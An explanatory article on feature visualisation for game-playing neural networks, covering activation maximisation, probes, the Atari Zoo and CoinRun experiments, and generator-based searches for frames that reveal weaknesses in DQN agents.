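# What game-playing neural networks "dream" of, and whether generated inputs reveal the concepts they use

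## What is meant by a game-playing network's "dreams"

A neural network that plays chess, Go or a video game is a long calculation that turns a description of the current game state into a preference for some moves over others. Its designers choose the form of the calculation, but training sets the numbers in it, called weights, which are unlabelled. One way to investigate them is feature visualisation, which means making or choosing a picture, here a game screen or a board position, that should show what some part of the network responds to. Pictures produced by a search or a decoder, rather than taken from a recorded game, are nicknamed "dreams".

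Researchers make such pictures in the hope of learning which concepts a network uses. A concept is a property of a game state that people can name, such as "the queen is attacked". *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) defines a concept formally as a function, written in advance by a person, that takes a position and returns a number. One of its examples returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

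### What goes in and what comes out

An emulated Atari game has a colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which receives a reduced version of that screen. Software turns each frame grey, shrinks it, crops it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four frames, so the network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers at a time. A single frame doesn't show velocity, but the network can infer movement from several, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. An artificial input for this network therefore also consists of four frames, which may not fit together as consecutive moments of a game.

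A DQN has one output for each joystick action. Each output is a Q-value, a prediction of the reward that will follow if the player takes that action. Other designs have a policy (preferences over moves) and a value (one number estimating how well the game will go). *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collects networks of both kinds, trained with seven learning algorithms on 55 Atari games.

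AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, has a policy and a value too. In chess, its network receives a stack of 8 × 8 grids called planes. Twelve planes show the pieces, one for each piece type on each side, with a 1 on every square that holds such a piece and a 0 elsewhere. Further planes record repetitions, the side to move, castling rights and two move counters. One position fills 21 planes, and the usual version adds the seven preceding positions, for a total of 119. The value output is the expected result of the game. The policy output is a probability for each possible move, laid out as 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares. During play, a tree search uses both outputs to explore continuations, but McGrath and colleagues study the network without the search, as is done in most attempts to picture what such a network has learned.

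Planes are a convention, and some chess networks don't use them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a network with 270 million weights that takes the position as a line of text, so a search has no board-shaped grid of numbers to adjust.

### Units, channels and directions

The network computes in layers between input and output. Each number it computes along the way is a unit, and the unit's value for a given input is its activation. The AlphaZero network has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations after each of its 20 main layers. The 256 is the number of channels. A channel is one unit repeated at every square of the board, so the network does the same calculation at e4 as at a1. McGrath and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a channel that is positive on the square of the opponent's queen when the queen can be captured, and zero everywhere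 else.

A property that people can name need not correspond to a single channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill*, shows a unit in an image classifier that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. The article suggests treating a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point in an "activation space", where each unit is an axis and a direction is a weighted combination of units. Random directions were often interpretable too, though less often than the axes. In a chess network, a direction for "the queen is attacked" would be a list of weights v that gives a higher weighted sum of activations when the queen is attacked than when it is not.

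### The formula

Activation maximisation is the search for an input that makes a chosen part of the network as active as possible:

x∗ = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x is a candidate input, such as a stack of four frames or of 119 planes, and a(x) is the activation of the target when the network receives x. R(x) is the regulariser, a penalty that is large for inputs that look like noise, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. "Argmax" means the x that makes the bracketed expression largest, and x∗ is that input. The network's weights stay fixed while the input changes. In practice the search starts from noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the input that raise the value of the bracketed expression, so it finds a good x but not necessarily the best one.

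The target can be a unit, a whole channel, a move in the policy, the value, or a direction v in a layer's activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) targets a direction in image networks by setting a(x) to f(x)·v divided by the length of f(x), where f(x) is the vector of the layer's activations. This makes a(x) largest when the activations point along v.

Notation varies. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write a(x) − R(x) and include the weighting in R. The earliest version had no penalty and limited the search to inputs of a fixed overall size. Some constraint is necessary, because an unconstrained search tends to return patterns of fine noise that strongly activate the target but look like nothing recognisable. This problem seems to be worse for game networks than for image classifiers. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of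 Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) reports that even with the typical regularisers, the results were far outside the range of valid game states.

### Where the method and the word came from

The idea comes from neuroscience. Nguyen and colleagues recount that in the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular angle. Such an image is the cell's preferred stimulus. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) applied the idea to artificial networks and named it activation maximisation. Their networks were small, trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural photographs. They ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which they took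 as a sign that the pattern characterised the unit well.

The dream terminology dates from June 2015, when three Google engineers, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, published pictures made with image classifiers. They made some by searching for an image that would produce a named output such as "banana". For others, they started with a photograph, chose a layer of the network, and strengthened whatever was already active there. If a patch of cloud slightly excited bird-related units, the procedure made the patch more bird-like, which excited those units more, until a detailed bird appeared. When they started from pure noise and zoomed in between rounds, the same loop produced endless fantastical buildings, which they captioned as neural net "dreams". Two weeks later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*, released the code, and the name remained in use. TensorFlow's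 *DeepDream*, a tutorial for programmers, also describes the result as dream-like and compares the process to a child finding shapes in clouds.

The comparison to dreams is about how the pictures look. A separate procedure changed the pixels using measurements from the classifier, which was not running on its own while idle. DeepDream uses the formula above with a(x) extended to all the units of a layer at once, so a DeepDream picture does not isolate what any one unit responds to. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) makes the same distinction between showing what is "interesting to the network" and the later work on individual neurons.

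### Three kinds of picture under one name

For game-playing networks the word now covers, loosely, pictures that come about in three different ways.

The technique for synthesising inputs derives directly from the 2009 method. Such and colleagues ran the search on networks that play Seaquest, an Atari game with submarines. The picture synthesised for one output of a network trained with the Rainbow algorithm seemed to contain submarine positions and the seabed. The search gave no interpretable picture for the outputs of a DQN trained on the same game.

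An edited position starts from a real one. In *Concept backpropagation*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) took positions from chess on a 6 × 6 board and searched for a small set of pieces to add or remove that would raise the score of a detector for "threat on a queen". The detector used the network's activations as input, and a second network penalised illegal positions. Most edits raised the score, but many also changed pieces with no apparent bearing on the queen. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect this happens because a piece is either on a square or not, rather than because of how the network represents the threat. The edited positions depend on both the network and the detector, so an oddity could come from either.

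Some agents contain a world model, a learned network that predicts how the game will continue. A decoder can turn the model's internal states into frames without searching for an exciting input. The word "dream" fits better here, since the model can run forward without the real game. Each frame shows the decoder's rendering of a whole internal state rather than the preferred stimulus of a unit.

### Probes

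The detector that Hammersborg and Strümke used is a probe, a small model trained to predict the value of a concept from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many positions and records the activations z of one layer. A program computes the true value of the concept for each position. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·z + b is as close as possible to the true value (for yes-or-no concepts, after squeezing the sum into the range from 0 to 1), and tests the probe on positions not used in the fitting. The weights w are a direction in activation space, so a probe can also supply the target for generating a picture.

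McGrath and colleagues trained probes on up to 100,000 positions per concept, with a penalty that pushed each probe to rely on few of the 16,384 activations. One concept was the total score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, gives a position. From the tenth layer onwards in a sufficiently trained network, the probes predicted this score with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The probes could also detect whether the opponent threatened mate. They did poorly at every layer on some concepts, disproportionately those concerning pawns. The penalty may be partly responsible, because pawns are numerous and spread over the board.

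A probe's high score means little without a baseline. The input already contains all the information about the position, so a layer can only make some of it easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews two further problems found by researchers who probe language models. Probes recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe can score well on randomly assigned labels by memorising them, in which case the score reflects the probe rather than the network. Simple linear probes are less prone to memorising labels.

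### Responding, encoding and using

Suppose a search aimed at one unit of a chess network returns a position in which a queen is under attack. Someone could cite this position in support of any of three claims, which require very different evidence to establish.

The weakest claim is that the unit responds to the generated input. This can be checked by feeding the position into the network and reading the unit's activation. It is almost guaranteed to be true, because the search was for an input that activates the unit. Noise patterns pass the same check. The claim also doesn't show what else the unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face-detecting unit in an image classifier that responded to both human and lion faces, and note that an image made to excite the output for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the output for "impala" as well.

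The network encodes the concept if its activations differ, in a readable way, between positions where a queen is attacked and positions where none is. One picture cannot establish this, because the claim is about many positions. A probe with proper controls can, and it may succeed even when no single unit has an interpretable picture, because the information lies along a direction in activation space. However, McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe's results cannot show whether it has found the concept or another property that reliably goes with it.

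A network uses a concept if changing the encoded information changes its moves or evaluation in the expected way. Neither a picture nor a probe shows this. The probe is trained separately, after the network, and as Belinkov observes, the measurement does not involve the task the network performs. He describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy on language data in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the resulting networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps never access.

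McGrath and colleagues came a step closer to explaining AlphaZero's play by predicting its value output from a set of human concepts. Early in training, material was the main predictor, while king safety and mobility became important only later. These results are correlations, and McGrath and colleagues say that their probing does not measure causation. Showing which concepts the network relied on requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, the weights or the game.

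*Feature Visualization* defends synthesised pictures on the ground that they separate what causes a behaviour from what merely accompanies the cause. In real frames, a submarine may always appear with a certain stretch of seabed, but a search can draw one without the other. This helps identify what activates a unit, but whether the activation affects the move depends on the rest of the network. Searching for inputs that raise a policy output is more informative about the move, because the picture then shows something that increases the preference for it. The picture still does not show which internal information caused the increase, or whether the same thing happens in positions that occur in play.

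In Google's best-known example from 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues searched for images that a classifier would score highly as "dumbbell". The resulting images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers concluded that the network had failed to separate the object from the person holding it, and suggested that it had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm. This kind of search is a good way to notice such a flaw, because a test on ordinary photographs could miss it if those photographs also had arms in them. Their post mentions only one constraint on the search, that images should share simple statistics with natural ones, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the arms probably came from the classifier.

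The explanation is a guess, and the post reports no check of it, such as a count of the training photographs. It also doesn't test whether the classifier relies on arms when it labels a real photograph. Such a test could paint out the arm and see whether the score for "dumbbell" falls, or use a photograph of dumbbells on a rack. The classifier might label dumbbells on a rack correctly every time. A search for the highest possible score will still add an arm if it raises the score at all, even when the dumbbell alone would have been enough for the correct label.

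## Optimising the pixels of a game screen directly

The dumbbell pictures came from a photograph classifier. To run the same kind of search on a network that plays an Atari game, a researcher replaces the photograph with a stack of four game frames and lets the search adjust all 28,224 numbers in it. The procedure has few steps, but most involve a choice that can change how the picture looks.

### Running the search

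The researcher first picks a target in the network, such as a single unit or a whole channel. The usual Atari network has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the screen, then a fully connected layer, where each unit can draw on the whole screen, and then the outputs. A unit at one position in a convolutional layer depends on only a patch of the screen, so optimising for it changes only that patch. Optimising for a whole channel uses the sum of its responses at every position, which tends to cover the screen with copies of the same pattern.

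Optimising a screen for one of the network's outputs needs more care. A policy network computes a raw score for each move and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of jumping can therefore rise because the scores of the other moves fell, and the resulting screen may contain no reason to jump. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising the raw score produces better-looking pictures, though it also mentions that this may simply be because the conversion makes the search harder. A DQN has no such conversion, but a screen can raise the Q-value of one action just by being a good situation for every action.

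Next, the researcher fills the four frames with random noise and runs the network on them. Backpropagation, the calculation that training uses to work out how to change each weight, here works out how to change each pixel. The result is the gradient, which lists how much the bracketed expression would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Every pixel then takes a small step in the direction that increases it:

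x ← x + η∇ₓ[ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, η is the step size, and the other symbols are the same as in the earlier formula. The network then receives the changed frames, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

For a unit in the first layer, the search ends with a picture of the unit's filter. The unit multiplies each pixel in an 8 × 8 patch of each frame by a weight and adds up the products, so as long as it is active, its gradient is just the list of weights. The search therefore brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens those with negative weights. In deeper layers the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the search may miss the best input. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the problem is non-convex in general and that the search can end at a local maximum. The researcher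 also has to choose the step size and when to stop. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps for its pictures of an image classifier, and found that results seemed to keep improving as the number of steps grew exponentially.

Tuning the step size doesn't remove the fine noise that an unconstrained search produces. *Feature Visualization* traces part of this noise to filters that, in many layers, jump several pixels from one position to the next. Some pixels therefore fall under more filter positions than others and get larger gradients. The search then builds up a checkerboard pattern caused by the filter spacing rather than by anything in the game.

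Jitter counters this by shifting the input a few pixels in a random direction before each step. The checkerboard lands somewhere else each time, while a pattern that excites the target wherever it lies keeps growing. For photographs, *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again. A shift of 16 pixels is almost a fifth of the width of an 84-pixel Atari screen, and Such and colleagues shifted by only a few pixels. Position also often matters in a game. The oxygen meter in Seaquest, for example, is always in the same place, and strong jitter would smear a picture of it.

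The total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ ( |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ| )

On a black screen, a single white pixel with value 1 has a total variation of 4, one for each of its sides. A white square of 10 × 10 pixels has a total variation of 40, or 0.4 per pixel. The penalty therefore removes speckle and favours larger patches. It can also suppress the ball in Pong, which is closer to speckle than to a large patch, even though an agent's choice of move often depends on the ball. *Feature Visualization* notes that such penalties suppress genuine edges along with the noise.

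The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute pixel values. Without it, pixels that don't affect the target have zero gradient and keep their random starting values, which leaves noise around the generated pattern. The penalty pushes every pixel towards zero with the same force, so only pixels that raise the target enough to outweigh it stay nonzero. *SALVE* (2025), which covers image classifiers, penalises squared values instead, which affects very bright pixels strongly and faint ones hardly at all. If the weight λ on any of these penalties is too high, the highest-scoring image is a blank screen.

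Finally, the researcher repeats the search from several noise starts. Agreement between the results is a good sign, as it was for Erhan and colleagues. If the results disagree, either the target responds to several things or some of the searches got stuck. A much lower final activation suggests that a search got stuck. The results can also agree when the target responds to several things, because the search tends to return only the most extreme pattern. *Feature Visualization* therefore made several pictures at once, with a term in the formula that rewards differences between them. For one unit, the ordinary picture suggested the top of a dog's head. The varied set suggested fur texture, and real photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. The extra term can also add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, just to make the pictures differ.

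### What the Atari Zoo pictures contained

Such and colleagues ran the search on pre-trained DQN and Rainbow networks using Lucid, an open-source library that implements the techniques of *Feature Visualization*. They used only jitter for most pictures and added total variation and L1 penalties for some. For the third-layer pictures from Seaquest, they adjusted the settings by hand to improve image quality. This is a reason for caution, because someone who knows what Seaquest looks like may choose the settings that make the pictures look most like it.

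They could also check the pictures with their patch finder, which runs a network on frames from actual play, finds the frames in which a given filter responds most strongly, and marks the part of the screen responsible. Uber's *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019), a blog post by members of the same team, adds a third-layer unit from an agent trained with another algorithm, Ape-X. The table compares what the synthesised pictures seemed to contain with what the patch finder showed.

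| Target | Synthesised picture | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, Ape-X, third layer, one unit | Submarine-like blobs all over the screen | Strongest patches contain the player's submarine |
| Seaquest, Rainbow, third layer, first unit | Objects that blink between frames | Strongest response when the submarine blinks, about to run out of oxygen |
| Seaquest, Rainbow, third layer, third unit | No clear reading | Strongest response when the submarine nears the top of the water |
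| Seaquest, Rainbow, first output | Submarine positions and seabed | No check reported |
| Seaquest, DQN, outputs | Nothing interpretable | No check reported |
| Freeway, Rainbow, fully connected layer, one of three units | Lanes of the road | No check reported |
| Pong, DQN and Rainbow, third layer | Vertical lines and small ball-like objects | No check reported |

The Ape-X unit is the best-supported case. The researchers first noticed it in a video of the network's activations during play, where it seemed to follow the submarine, and the patch finder confirmed this on real frames. They synthesised a picture only after that, and when they fed it back into the network, the unit was highly active at every position. The picture is not a possible game state, because a real Seaquest screen has only one player's submarine, but a search aimed at a whole channel would be expected to cover the screen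 in copies. Uber describes each piece of evidence as anecdotal if taken alone. It is unclear whether anyone would have called the blobs submarines without having seen the video.

The blinking unit is a slightly stronger test of the synthesised pictures, because blinking is visible only by comparing the four frames, and the synthesised stack showed it. In Seaquest the submarine can blink when its oxygen is about to run out, so the unit could be useful to the agent. The patch finder also found a first-layer filter that responds to blinking objects, including the oxygen meter when it runs low. For the third unit in the same layer, the real frames gave a fairly simple answer, "the submarine is near the surface", which someone with only the synthesised picture would not have reached.

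The interpretations of the Freeway and Pong pictures are still unsettled. In their main text, Such and colleagues cite both as examples of pictures that can reveal a network's attention to critical features of the game, but in their caption for the Pong pictures they are more cautious and call for further exploration. The patch finder they describe works on convolutional filters, so it would not apply directly to the Freeway unit, which can respond to the whole screen.

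The contrast between the images for Rainbow's outputs and the DQN's is also less informative than it looks, because the outputs mean different things. A DQN output is a Q-value, whereas Rainbow splits the possible rewards into ranges and outputs a probability for each. The search therefore looked for a screen where the DQN gives an action a high value, but one where Rainbow gives a low reward a high probability. The pictures could differ because of the training algorithm, the meaning of the output being maximised, or both.

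### Searches that found nothing recognisable

Christian Rupprecht and two co-authors had less success in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They searched for frames that maximise an output of a DQN and tried most of the known remedies: total variation, Gaussian blurring, a method based on smoothed gradients, and random jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping. The images stayed far from any valid game state with each of them.

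Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that the common techniques cannot be applied directly to game-playing agents, and then searched through a generator trained on game frames. Their conclusion is broader than their evidence, which comes from a DQN. Such and colleagues got a few recognisable pictures from units inside their networks, though the two studies agree on the outputs of DQNs.

In 2020, another group ran into the same problem with CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin at the end. The network played well, failing about one level in 200. It received a single colour image of 64 × 64 pixels at a time, so a mismatch between stacked frames could not explain the problem. For comparison, the researchers also ran the search on an image classifier. The two networks gave comparable pictures in the first layer. In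 an intermediate layer, the classifier gave the usual detailed patterns, but the CoinRun network gave only blurry colour with no recognisable shapes.

The CoinRun researchers then tried to improve the search. They tried both larger and smaller jitter, but judged rotation and rescaling less suitable because the game never rotates or rescales its images. Many pictures had areas of extreme colour in the middle, such as pure black, white or red, so the researchers added a penalty on the activations of the first layer. These areas shrank, but the pictures were no easier to read.

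They also tried optimising for combinations of channels, chosen by a statistical method, instead of single channels. They tried a "caricature" as well, which starts from a reference image r and searches for an image x whose activations f(x) have the largest possible dot product with f(r). The result should exaggerate whatever the network detects in r. The caricature didn't help either, although it is often one of the easiest kinds of feature visualisation to get working, because its target is a whole pattern of activations that a real image has produced.

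Their remaining attempts changed the network instead of the search. They retrained it on a version of CoinRun that draws its characters and objects with randomly generated artwork. They added noise to the training images, either independently for each pixel or with neighbouring pixels varying together. They also briefly tried adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to fool it. None of these changes noticeably improved the pictures.

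### Pixel shortcuts

The CoinRun network did have recognisable features, even though optimising pixels failed to produce recognisable images of them. When the researchers looked at real frames that strongly activated the network, they found channels that picked out coins, buzzsaws and other objects.

They believe this happens because CoinRun requires little visual ability. A coin always looks much the same, so a network can recognise it from a small arrangement of pixels without representing its shape. This shortcut works on the narrow range of images that the game produces, but the search covers all possible images, where the shortcut can respond to almost anything.

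A made-up example shows how this would defeat the search. Suppose a unit adds up the brightness of three pixels and subtracts the brightness of three neighbouring ones, on a grey 64 × 64 screen with values from 0 to 1. On a coin, the three bright pixels have the value 0.8 and the three dark ones 0.3, which gives an activation of 1.5. If nothing else in the game gives more than 0.5, the unit is a perfect coin detector during play. A search would set the bright pixels to 1 and the dark ones to 0 and reach an activation of 3, twice that of a real coin. The other 4,090 pixels would make no difference, so an L1 penalty would turn them black, and total variation would smear the six that matter into a blob. No penalty of this kind could recover the rest of the coin, because the unit's activation doesn't depend on it.

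Rupprecht and colleagues seem to mean something similar when they write that the features in their networks are not complex enough to reconstruct typical frames. If so, the missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as a model of what game frames look like.

Some of the CoinRun network's mistakes during normal play fit the explanation. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, and the network responded to it as a coin. Its estimated chance of finishing the level rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step. In another, the player's own crouching figure against a mottled background triggered the network's response to buzzsaws, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. The researchers also calculated how much each activation in one layer contributed to the value output. In one frame, chosen as an illustration, the top ten combinations of channel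 and position accounted for more than 80% of the total. One would expect this if a few small arrangements of pixels largely determined the output, but a network that recognised whole objects could also produce a few strong responses.

The retraining experiments are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Random artwork should make it more difficult to rely on fixed arrangements of pixels, yet the pictures stayed just as poor. The researchers answer that the modified game may still have been solvable with simple shortcuts. That is possible, but their answer would be more convincing if they had said in advance how much variety would be enough. They also mention that the gradient must pass back through all the earlier layers to reach the pixels, which could spoil the pictures generated for every later layer. They leave open which property of the search produces the extreme colours.

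The Atari results don't fully fit either. Seaquest draws its submarine the same way every time, so a network should be at least as likely to learn shortcuts there as in CoinRun, yet optimising for the Ape-X unit still produced submarine-like blobs. Perhaps the submarine is so small on an 84 × 84 screen that a shortcut for detecting it looks nearly the same as the submarine itself. Nobody appears to have tested this.

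One could test the explanation directly by scrambling the pixels of a real frame containing a coin, a few at a time, and recording how many must remain intact for the coin channel to stay active. If the explanation is right, pasting only those pixels into an unrelated image should activate the channel about as strongly as a coin does. The CoinRun paper reports no such experiment, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

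There is better evidence that simple games allow very small solutions in general. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) trained networks on a version of Pong that supplies the positions of the ball and both paddles, and the ball's velocity, as numbers. After pruning, a network with 37 parameters still averaged a perfect score of 21. The study also traced a flaw in the learned policies to the opponent, a simple program that moves its paddle to follow the ball. The position of that paddle therefore roughly indicates where the ball is. This shortcut involves objects rather than pixels, so it doesn't explain the blurry pictures, but it shows how little a network may need to learn to play such a game well.

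### Newer methods

Methods for visualising image classifiers have improved since the CoinRun experiments. *Feature Visualization* already described an image as a sum of waves and adjusted the waves instead of the pixels, which gave better pictures faster. Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), which *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses, also fixes the strength of every wave and lets the search change only where each wave's peaks fall. The picture therefore keeps the overall balance of coarse and fine detail found in natural images, and the search can no longer raise the activation by adding a lot of fine noise.

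*VITAL* (2025) instead compares the network's activations for the generated picture with its activations for real reference images. In each of several earlier layers, it sorts both sets by size and penalises the difference between values of the same rank. A pattern of six extreme pixels on a black background would incur a large penalty, because real frames activate the early layers in many other ways.

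As of October 2026, there seems to be no published attempt to use MACO or VITAL on a game-playing network. MACO would have to take its wave strengths from game frames, which have hard edges and large flat areas that photographs lack. VITAL would need reference frames from play, so a coin in the resulting picture might come from those frames even if the unit responds to only a few of the coin's pixels.

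Recent studies of game-playing agents have mostly used methods other than pixel optimisation. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) calculates how much each of 16 features contributed to an agent's decisions over 1,000 episodes of Atari play. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies five kinds of agent in CoinRun by examining their attention and reconstructing frames from their internal codes. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (2026) trains a second network to split a DQN's activations into separate features. Many of these features were interpretable, but a large number never activated.

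A study of the game Heist gives another reason why maximisation may be the wrong tool for some networks. In Heist, the player collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then reaches a gem. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a post summarising a master's thesis, examines a network modelled on the CoinRun one, with the same number of convolutional layers. The experimenter placed each of the four objects in turn at the same spot in a maze and recorded the activations as the agent approached. The same channels responded to all four objects. Their activations rose and fell almost in parallel (average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two of the later layers), but at different levels, which indicated which object it was. Strongly negative activations also marked the places that the agent still had to visit.

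The post reports no synthesised pictures. If its account of the network is right, maximising such a channel's activation would at best produce the one object with the highest level and miss the other three. It would also move away from the negative values that mark where the agent has to go, though minimising the channel would fix this. To find the other three objects, the search would have to target a chosen level c, for instance by maximising −(a(x) − c)², and the researcher would need to know from real frames which levels to try.

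## Searching through a generator trained on game frames

When Rupprecht and colleagues searched over pixels directly, the results were far from any valid game screen, whatever penalties they added. They therefore trained a generator, a second network that turns a short code into a game frame, and searched over the codes instead. This narrowed the search from every possible arrangement of pixels to the images the generator can produce.

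### Training the generator

The generator in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* is a variational autoencoder (VAE), made up of an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder compresses a frame s into a mean μ and a spread σ for each of the 100 entries in a code. The decoder reconstructs the frame as ŝ from a code drawn at random using those means and spreads. The training data are 10,000 frames of the agent's own play, with one action in ten chosen at random for variety. Training takes about four hours on one graphics card, and the agent's weights stay fixed throughout.

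An ordinary VAE learns to make ŝ match s pixel by pixel, which works badly for Pong. If the ball covers 4 of the 7,056 pixels, the decoder can leave it out at almost no cost. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore trained theirs to minimise a sum of three terms:

L(s) = Lₚ(s) + ηLₐ(s) + λKL(s), with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001

Lₚ is the squared pixel error, with each pixel weighted by its saliency, an estimate of how strongly the pixel affects the agent's output. In Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the submarine and nearby enemies. If the four pixels of the Pong ball held 40% of the total saliency, leaving out the ball would greatly increase Lₚ.

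Lₐ is the squared difference between the agent's outputs for the real frame and for the copy. If the agent gives three actions the Q-values 1, 2 and 4 on the real frame, and 1, 2 and 3 on the copy, Lₐ is 1.

KL measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the codes stay near this curve, a random draw from it usually decodes to something like a game frame, so it is a sensible starting point for the search.

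Lₚ and Lₐ both depend on the agent, so they train the decoder to reconstruct most accurately whatever seems to matter for the agent's choices. An object with low saliency may come out blurred or missing, either because the agent ignores it or because the saliency method missed it. Rupprecht and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that saliency methods can produce believable maps even for networks with random weights.

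### The target functions

Once the generator is ready, the search adjusts x = (μ, σ) to minimise

E(x) = T(q) + αR(x)

where q is the list of Q-values that the agent gives to the decoded frame, R(x) is again the distance from the Gaussian, and α sets its weight. T is the target function, which the researcher chooses. To find frames in which the agent values moving left, T is minus the Q-value of "left". Other targets use all the Q-values at once:

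T⁻(q) = Σ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ)

T⁺(q) = −T⁻(−q)

T±(q) = T⁻(q) − T⁺(q)

T⁻ is a weighted average in which the largest Q-value counts most, so it's a smooth stand-in for the maximum. T⁺ is a smooth stand-in for the minimum. The number β sets how closely they follow the true maximum and minimum. Minimising T⁻ gives low-value frames, maximising T⁺ gives high-value frames, and maximising T± gives critical frames, in which one action is much better than another. (Since the search minimises E, T⁺ and T± have to go in with a minus sign, which the paper's formulas leave out.)

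Suppose the agent gives "left", "right" and "up" the Q-values 1, 2 and 4, and β is 1. The weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72, e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁴ ≈ 54.60, so

T⁻ = (1 × 2.72 + 2 × 7.39 + 4 × 54.60) / 64.71 ≈ 3.65

The same calculation with weights e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻⁴ gives T⁺ ≈ 1.36, so T± ≈ 2.28. With β = 5, the three results are about 4.00, 1.01 and 2.99, very close to the true maximum, minimum and difference.

A frame in which all three actions have the value 3 gives T⁻ = 3, T⁺ = 3 and T± = 0. This frame scores better than the earlier one in both the low-value search, because 3 is less than 3.65, and the high-value search, because 3 is more than 1.36. The low-value target scores a frame by its best action and the high-value target scores it by its worst, so "low-value" means that none of the agent's actions is worth much, and "high-value" means that even its worst action is worth a lot.

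Many of the resulting pictures make sense to someone who knows the games. In Name This Game, which is set underwater, critical frames showed the player near the pipe that refills the air supply. In Kung Fu Master, they showed enemies approaching from both sides while the player's health was low. Rupprecht and colleagues also published four random samples for each of about 50 Atari games, all made with the same settings, so hand-picking is less of a worry than with the hand-tuned Seaquest pictures from the Atari Zoo.

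### Playing from reconstructed frames

To test the generator, Rupprecht and colleagues passed every frame of the game through the encoder and decoder and had the agent choose its moves from the reconstructions alone. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| What the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Copies from a plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
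| Copies with saliency weighting only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Copies from the full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the agent went from winning by 14 points to losing by 8 when it played from the plain VAE's copies of the frames, presumably because the ball was missing. The full method restored the original score. In Atlantis, scores differed little between the methods. In Q*bert, the agent lost more than half of its score even with the full method, so the copies still left out something it needed.

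A good score in this test means that copies of ordinary frames contain enough for the agent to play well. It doesn't mean that the frames found by a search are valid, because a search visits codes that no real frame produced. A person may also be unable to see in a copy what the agent responds to. Lₐ rewards the decoder for any copy that draws the right outputs from the agent, which could include a Pong screen where a faint smudge affects the agent as the ball would. The test also doesn't cover Seaquest, the game that produced the paper's best-known finding.

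### Low oxygen in Seaquest

Rupprecht and colleagues searched for Seaquest frames that raise the Q-value of each action in turn. For every action, many of the frames showed the oxygen meter low or very low. Low oxygen would be unsurprising only in frames made for "up", because the submarine then has to surface or its crew suffocates. They inferred that the agent had not learned to surface when oxygen runs low. They then ran the agent several times and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not collisions.

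The rollouts establish the flaw on their own, but it is less clear that the pictures were good evidence for it. An agent that often suffocates spends a lot of time with little oxygen, so many of the generator's 10,000 training frames probably showed a low meter. The generator would then draw low meters often, whatever the target. The paper doesn't report how many of the samples showed low oxygen, or how many would have done so with no target. If the two proportions were the same, the search would have added nothing.

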